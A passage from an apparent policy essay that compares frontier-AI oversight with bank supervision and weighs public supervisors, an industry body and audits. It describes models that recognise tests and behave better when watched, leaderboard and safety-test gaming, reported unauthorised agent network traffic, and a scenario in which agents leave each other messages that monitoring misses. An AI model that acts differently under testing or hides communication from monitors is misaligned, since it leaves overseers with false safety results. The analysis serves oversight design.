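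LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as people voted on the released model. It also said any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. But it promised to mark some scores as provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

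The operators are right that new votes will correct for luck. They are also right that the study's simulation doesn't measure the real advantage, because the researchers chose how much the simulated models varied. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of its authors work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, though they disclose this.

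But a company can also use private tests to find the version whose style voters like best, and more votes won't remove that advantage. The operators consider this a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers find their best models, but that is true only if voters' preferences match what makes a model useful. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of the site's data in models' training from zero to 70%. The models' win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. The operators object that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the site. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the operators' early replies had failed to address the main problem, that the system encouraged companies to enter dozens of models and publish only the winner.

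Meta's own entry is better evidence than the simulation. In April 2025 an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place in the ranking. The operators later said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). When they tested the version that the public could download, it came 32nd. Meta had partly disclosed the difference by labelling its entry as experimental, but the high rank still went to a model that most people could not use, which defeated the purpose of the ranking.

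This gaming targeted a website's measure for commercial advantage, and no safety rule was at stake. Developers could game a safety test the same way, by testing many versions in private and submitting the one that looked safest. No developer is publicly known to have done this, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because developers normally try many versions of a model before choosing one to release.

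### Models that recognise tests

A safety test can also mislead people when the developer has not distorted it. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and some behave better when they do. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect laboratory tests, but a model can learn to detect tests without anybody intending it. Developers train models on many automatically graded tasks, and a model that learns to identify what the grader rewards will probably score higher.

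Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can count how often it mentions being tested. During the training of one OpenAI model, the reported share with such mentions rose from 2% to over 20%. The model may also have suspected a test without writing it down, and it may sometimes have mentioned one without changing what it did.

To see how this could affect a result, suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of situations when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the rate of misbehaviour that testers measure is

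(1 − a) × 10%

If the model recognised 2% of tests, they would measure 9.8%, and if it recognised 20%, they would measure 8%. If it learned to recognise 90%, they would measure only 1%, and the model would appear ten times safer although its behaviour outside tests had not changed.

A developer that reports the 1% in good faith has not gamed anything, though officials who rely on the number will be just as wrong. The case changes if the developer knows that its model recognises most of the tests and leaves this out of its report, and changes further if it chooses one training method over another because it improves the score in this way. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but a drop in how often the model's output mentions being tested won't prove that they have succeeded, because training may only have removed the mentions.

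### How the evidence compares with banking

The evidence that AI developers game safety rules is much weaker than the evidence that banks game capital rules. The German study could compare banks' low risk estimates with actual defaults, and studies of other countries and other types of risk also found that banks reported less risk when they were short of capital.

Research on AI safety rules has nothing comparable to the bank studies. The leaderboard study comes closest because it has a large sample and tested identical models, but it concerns a commercial ranking, and the size of the advantage is disputed. The evidence on safety frameworks consists of a few published revisions, one unresolved allegation and the companies' own explanations. Statistics would also be less informative than they were for banks because there are only a handful of leading developers, and the catastrophes that the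 frameworks are meant to prevent are too rare to count as researchers counted defaults.

Developers have the opportunity to game these measures because they decide what to promise, run many of the tests and hold most of the data. They also have a motive, since a model that fails a test may be delayed while competitors release theirs. This justifies closer checking, but it doesn't prove that any particular developer has gamed a safety rule.

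The lack of proof offers little reassurance, because SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months by December 2026 and officials had little access to the internal records that would show why a developer changed a test or a threshold. The German banks' estimates also looked unremarkable from outside until researchers could compare them, loan by loan, in the central bank's register.

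## Which lessons from other industries apply to frontier AI?

Most of the reasons for giving each large bank its own supervisors also apply to frontier AI developers. But an AI supervisor would have less evidence to work with, because there is no agreed way to measure the worst risks, and might have to act before any harm was visible. People who want closer oversight disagree about who should have the power to act. That power could go to a government agency or an industry body, or the law could set fixed rules and leave auditors to check compliance.

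### Is supervision necessary?

Wills would reserve supervision for cases where no other form of regulation would work and the aim justifies giving officials so much discretion. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* concludes that frontier AI passes this test, because other forms of regulation could not control the risks without also losing much of the benefit.

Under the system Wills proposes, the law would forbid companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accepted supervision. At first, supervisors would mostly gather information and spread good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence. They could also see how a developer was using models it hadn't released.

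The usual alternative is detailed rules. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) accept that such rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but argue that they quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They would start with broad principles and close oversight, then add more rules as officials learned what worked. Their approach assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at designing them. They concede that anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules from the start.

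The claim that nothing else would work is the weakest part of Wills's case, since nobody has tried the alternatives for long. California's law is less than a year old, and Illinois's mandatory audits don't begin until 2028. But waiting for those laws to fail would be a bad plan if the first clear failure could be a catastrophe.

### Five conditions for a dedicated team

Dedicated teams are expensive, so governments have mostly kept them for industries that meet five conditions: there are few firms, they can game fixed checks, they are hard for outsiders to understand, they change quickly, and their failures could do enormous harm. Governments didn't necessarily choose these industries for those reasons, and nuclear plants may have resident inspectors partly because nuclear accidents frighten voters. Still, the conditions make sense, and frontier AI meets all of them to some degree.

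The evidence is thinnest on gaming. Developers have many opportunities to game safety rules, but there is little public proof that they have.

Frontier AI is hard to understand, which also makes a supervisor's job harder. Bank supervisors who don't understand a business can question its manager, but at an AI developer there may be nobody who can explain why a model did something. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised network traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A supervisor working on site might not have understood it either.

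The case is stronger on speed. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, report that AI's abilities are doubling about every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. Between two annual audits, an ability that doubles every five months would grow by a factor of

2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3

Supervisors can be too slow as well. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent almost seven months on an enforcement agreement they never finished. In that time, the same AI ability would grow by a factor of 2.6.

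Whether the stakes justify the cost depends on a probability that nobody knows. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports a warning from Amodei in September 2026 that, within six to twelve months, powerful misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose that five developers each had a team of 50 supervisors. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so the teams would cost about $250 million. If the damage they might prevent came to $200 billion, they would pay for themselves by reducing its yearly probability by

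$250 million ÷ $200 billion = 0.125%

or one chance in 800. That seems a low bar, but the sum leaves out the cost of delaying useful products, and no one can show that supervisors would clear it. Wills himself describes many of the most serious risks as speculative.

There are still few enough frontier developers for officials to assign a supervisory team to each. Thomas says that only a handful of models on the market have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. The number of developers may grow, however. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, rivalled more expensive American systems. If dozens of companies could build such models, a team for each would be impractical, and officials would have to reserve teams for the most dangerous developers.

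### Where the comparison with banks and reactors breaks down

Banking has capital ratios, and nuclear power has estimates of how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage. Both measures are imperfect, but frontier AI has no agreed equivalent for catastrophic risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that models soon score so highly on many tests that the tests stop being informative, that published results often omit their uncertainty, and that a certificate loses its meaning when the certified system changes. The lack of a reliable measure strengthens the case for supervision over fixed rules, because legislators have no good number to put in a rule. It also weakens a supervisor's position in any dispute. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found it hard to make demands of a bank that met its ratios, and an AI supervisor would often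 have no ratio to cite.

A second difference is that some mistakes can't be undone. Aviation authorities could ground the 737 MAX, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Theft of the weights would create the same problem. This strengthens the case for supervision before release, since an official who needs a year to get a fault repaired can't help if the model is already on thousands of computers. Supervision can do much less after release because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, there is no longer a company for the supervisor to work inside. Thomas would instead make American businesses responsible for any published model they offer, and would let them use only models registered as having passed safety tests. This would not cover people who run a model privately.

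The case is weaker still because a bank generally needs a country's permission to take deposits there, whereas a developer can train a model in one country and sell access to it everywhere. Thomas would bar cloud companies and resellers from offering foreign models without certification. This would probably stop most businesses from using uncertified foreign models, but not a determined individual. It also wouldn't let American officials see what a Chinese developer was doing with unreleased models. That would take an agreement between governments, which would be much harder to reach with China than it was among the twelve countries behind the first Basel standard. A national supervisor could still reduce the danger from domestic developers.

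Supervision could also create a security risk. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset, whereas a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Officials could reduce the risk by examining weights only on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI's internal code and documents. The officials' notes would still be worth stealing, particularly a list of weaknesses in several companies' safeguards. However, supervisors who checked developers' own security might prevent more thefts than they caused.

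The gap in pay and expertise between supervisors and the companies they oversee is wider in frontier AI than in banking. Wills thinks governments can attract some talented people by offering public service and real authority. Some will accept, since researchers already work at nonprofits such as METR. But a supervisor whose staff know much less than the developer's will tend to accept the developer's explanations, and this risk weakens the case for an ordinary government agency in particular. The obstacle is mainly the rules on public pay, since $250 million a year is a small sum for a government or for this industry.

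### A public supervisor

The best argument for a government supervisor is that the same people would have full access to a developer, have the legal power to make it change course, and answer to the public.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose making that power specific by giving supervisors a short published list of actions they could stop: a training run above a stated size, the release of a model above a stated level of ability, and the use of agents outside a closed test environment. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the company, then to its board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. They propose setting this up by contract first and putting it into law later. A contract is quicker, but a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw from it.

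The main objection to continuous supervision is that officials might use their discretion arbitrarily. In June 2026 the US government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI without a published standard, and both companies called its actions excessive. A supporter of supervision can reply that the government used its power without a proper system to govern it. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei would allow the government to block a model only over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the others worse. He would also add protections against political favouritism.

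Such limits would help, but an AI supervisor would still have more freedom than a bank supervisor. A speech on the website of the BIS, an organisation for central banks, describes one view, in which the bank supervisor is a "gap-filler" who deals with risks that the rules miss. In frontier AI, the rules miss most of the risks, so supervisors would be making policy one company at a time. They also couldn't copy a settled answer from banking because, as Tarullo notes, the American agencies have never explained how supervision should relate to rules, beyond general references to safety and soundness.

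Officials could therefore be allowed to impose short emergency limits that lapse unless an independent panel renews them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar, with a fast right of appeal. A bad decision would then do damage for days or weeks instead of months.

Another worry is mission creep. Officials who can see everything a developer does will come under pressure to investigate discrimination, privacy and job losses too, and may neglect the catastrophic risks that justified their access. Wills would limit these officials to the most serious risks. However, the Council on Foreign Relations warns that the public won't trust a body that examines only what companies and security agencies fear. Legislators could assign the other subjects to other agencies. If they don't, the supervisor will be the only agency with the relevant documents, and people will reasonably ask why it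 isn't using them.

### An industry body under government oversight

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, leading developers would at first voluntarily submit models to the body up to 30 days before release, and later their models would have to pass its tests to be sold in the United States. The White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

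Thomas's version is the most detailed and comes much closer to continuous supervision. Examiners would look at how a developer chose its data, trained its models and monitored them after release. Even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. A government agency would approve the body's rules, could demand a new rule by a deadline, and could write the rule itself if the body's response was inadequate.

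The best argument for this design is that a private body could pay engineers $1 million a year and change its rules faster than an agency. Thomas admits that Congress could give a public regulator the same freedoms, but says it never has. Membership would also be compulsory, which deals with what an earlier article in Lawfare called the "collective action problem" of AI risk, in which a developer that takes more care can lose business to one that takes less.

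The main objection is that the largest companies would write rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, said that a small group of AI companies shouldn't set the rules for everyone (Le360, *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to companies paying the agencies that rated their debt, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 crisis. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts a limited role for self-regulatory bodies, but not as a substitute for public regulation.

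Thomas addresses much of this. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. Funding would come from a charge on companies that supply computing power, so no developer could threaten to withhold it. The government agency would decide which developers had to join. But a new independent member would need the support of a majority of the industry members as well as a majority of the independent ones. This requirement is meant to select people the industry respects, but it would also let the industry block anyone it expected to be strict. Thomas expects developers to want their rivals examined closely, which is plausible when a rule hurts one company more than another. That rivalry wouldn't help with a rule that was expensive for all of them.

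Fixed costs could protect large developers under any of these designs. A team of 50 would cost $50 million a year, which is 5% of the research budget of a company that spends $1 billion on research, but only 0.5% for one that spends $10 billion. Charging developers in proportion to their computing power would mostly solve that problem, but each developer would still have to pay for the staff it needs to answer examiners' questions.

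By mid-September the plan was stuck. Le360 reports that the industry would need a law to set up such a body, partly because competitors who agree on common rules risk being accused of running a cartel. It also reports that the president and his allies didn't want to constrain the industry.

### Rules with independent audits

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals from June 2026, describes the third design. The largest developers would have to test their models for the four risks Amodei lists, publish the results and regular risk reports, and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to review them. The government could block or deter a dangerous release, with fines tied to worldwide revenue.

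The best argument for rules like these is that they give companies more certainty and officials less room for favouritism. A developer knows in advance what it must do, and a court can decide whether it complied. Governments also need fewer experts, because private evaluators do most of the technical work. Amodei suggests that the government could license and inspect these evaluators. Bullock (2026) describes related proposals, by Dean Ball and by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which certified private regulators would compete for developers' business. A developer might choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would still need people who could tell good regulators from bad ones.

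The main objection is that an auditor can find a breach only where there is a rule. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes a complaint from Nathan Calvin of Encode that the framework Anthropic publishes for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal use. An auditor could therefore confirm that Anthropic had followed that document without learning whether its internal use was safe. Mowshowitz also discusses Calvin's criticism that a draft bill from Anthropic would set a very high bar for the government to block a model.

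Reporting rules have the same weakness. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that a developer's duty to tell the EU's AI Office about an accident depends on whether it counts as a "serious incident", and the scope of that term is uncertain. This uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

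Legislators could require a new audit whenever a developer makes a major change. That would be a considerable improvement on annual audits. But someone would have to define a major change, and a developer could avoid an audit by dividing one large change into ten small ones.

### Would regulation cost the United States its lead?

All three designs face the objection that they would help China. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Amodei wants a slower pace, but he also says that slowing down must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

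How much supervision would reduce the American lead in AI depends on what officials delay. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and each new model waits 30 days for a review before release. Customers then get every model a month late, which cuts the lead in products to five months. The delays don't add up, because developers can work on the next model while the current one is under review. Supervisors who only read documents and ask questions would cause even less delay.

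Stopping a training run or the internal use of a model sets a developer back further, because developers use their models to build better ones and a lost month could delay everything that follows. The objection is therefore strongest against the powers that would do most to control internal risks. Supporters can reply that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the weights, and that supervisors could insist on better security. Stopping research would still cause delay, which is a good reason to use that power rarely and briefly.

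### A stronger internal model in March

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of overseer matters. Suppose a developer passes its annual audit on 15 January. On 20 March it gives agents running on a stronger, unreleased model wide access to its research systems, where they can write code, start experiments and edit shared files. The company's monitoring software, designed for weaker agents, doesn't read the messages that agents leave for one another in those files, and nobody at the company has noticed.

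| Overseer | When it probably learns of the change | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Annual auditor | The following January | Report a breach, if a rule covers internal use |
| Embedded evaluator with ongoing access | Within days | Test the monitoring, warn the company, publish later |
| Public supervisor with a dedicated team | Before 20 March | Require tests, limit the agents' access or delay it |

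The auditor's January report was correct, and the company can cite it all year. By the next audit, the company may have replaced the model, and the auditor would struggle to establish whether it had deliberately delayed the new use until the January audit was over. California's officials might learn of the new use sooner from a quarterly summary, but the company would write that summary and might not know about the fault.

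An evaluator with ongoing access would probably read about the launch when employees did. METR's first test of Anthropic's monitoring took three weeks, so a similar test might expose the fault by about 10 April. If the company took the warning seriously, it could fix the software within days, and no official would need to act. If it disagreed, the evaluator could complain to the board and eventually publish. Publishing can take a while, as METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November.

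An evaluator who visits for a fixed period could miss the launch. For its first joint assessment, METR had access to the most capable internal models at four developers, but the assessment period ended on 16 March 2026, four days before the date in this example. Hassabis's industry body might also miss the launch, because the developer would have no release to submit for review. Thomas's version would require the model to pass tests before anyone used it internally.

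Public supervisors who attended planning meetings would probably hear about the launch in February. They might ask the head of research whether anyone had tried to get past the monitoring with the new model, and hear that the security staff had. The security staff might say that they had scheduled the test for April. The supervisors would then have found the problem without understanding the model. They could ask the company to start with a few agents that couldn't edit shared files, and order it to do so if it refused. They could also ask the other developers whether their monitoring had the same fault.

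This could go wrong in familiar ways. The team might be busy with another priority, or might believe the head of research and never ask the security staff. If an order took seven months to draft, the evaluator's public report would come out first. And if the supervisors delayed the launch and the test found nothing, the developer would have lost several weeks of faster research, while any competitor whose supervisors hadn't asked for the same test would have lost none.
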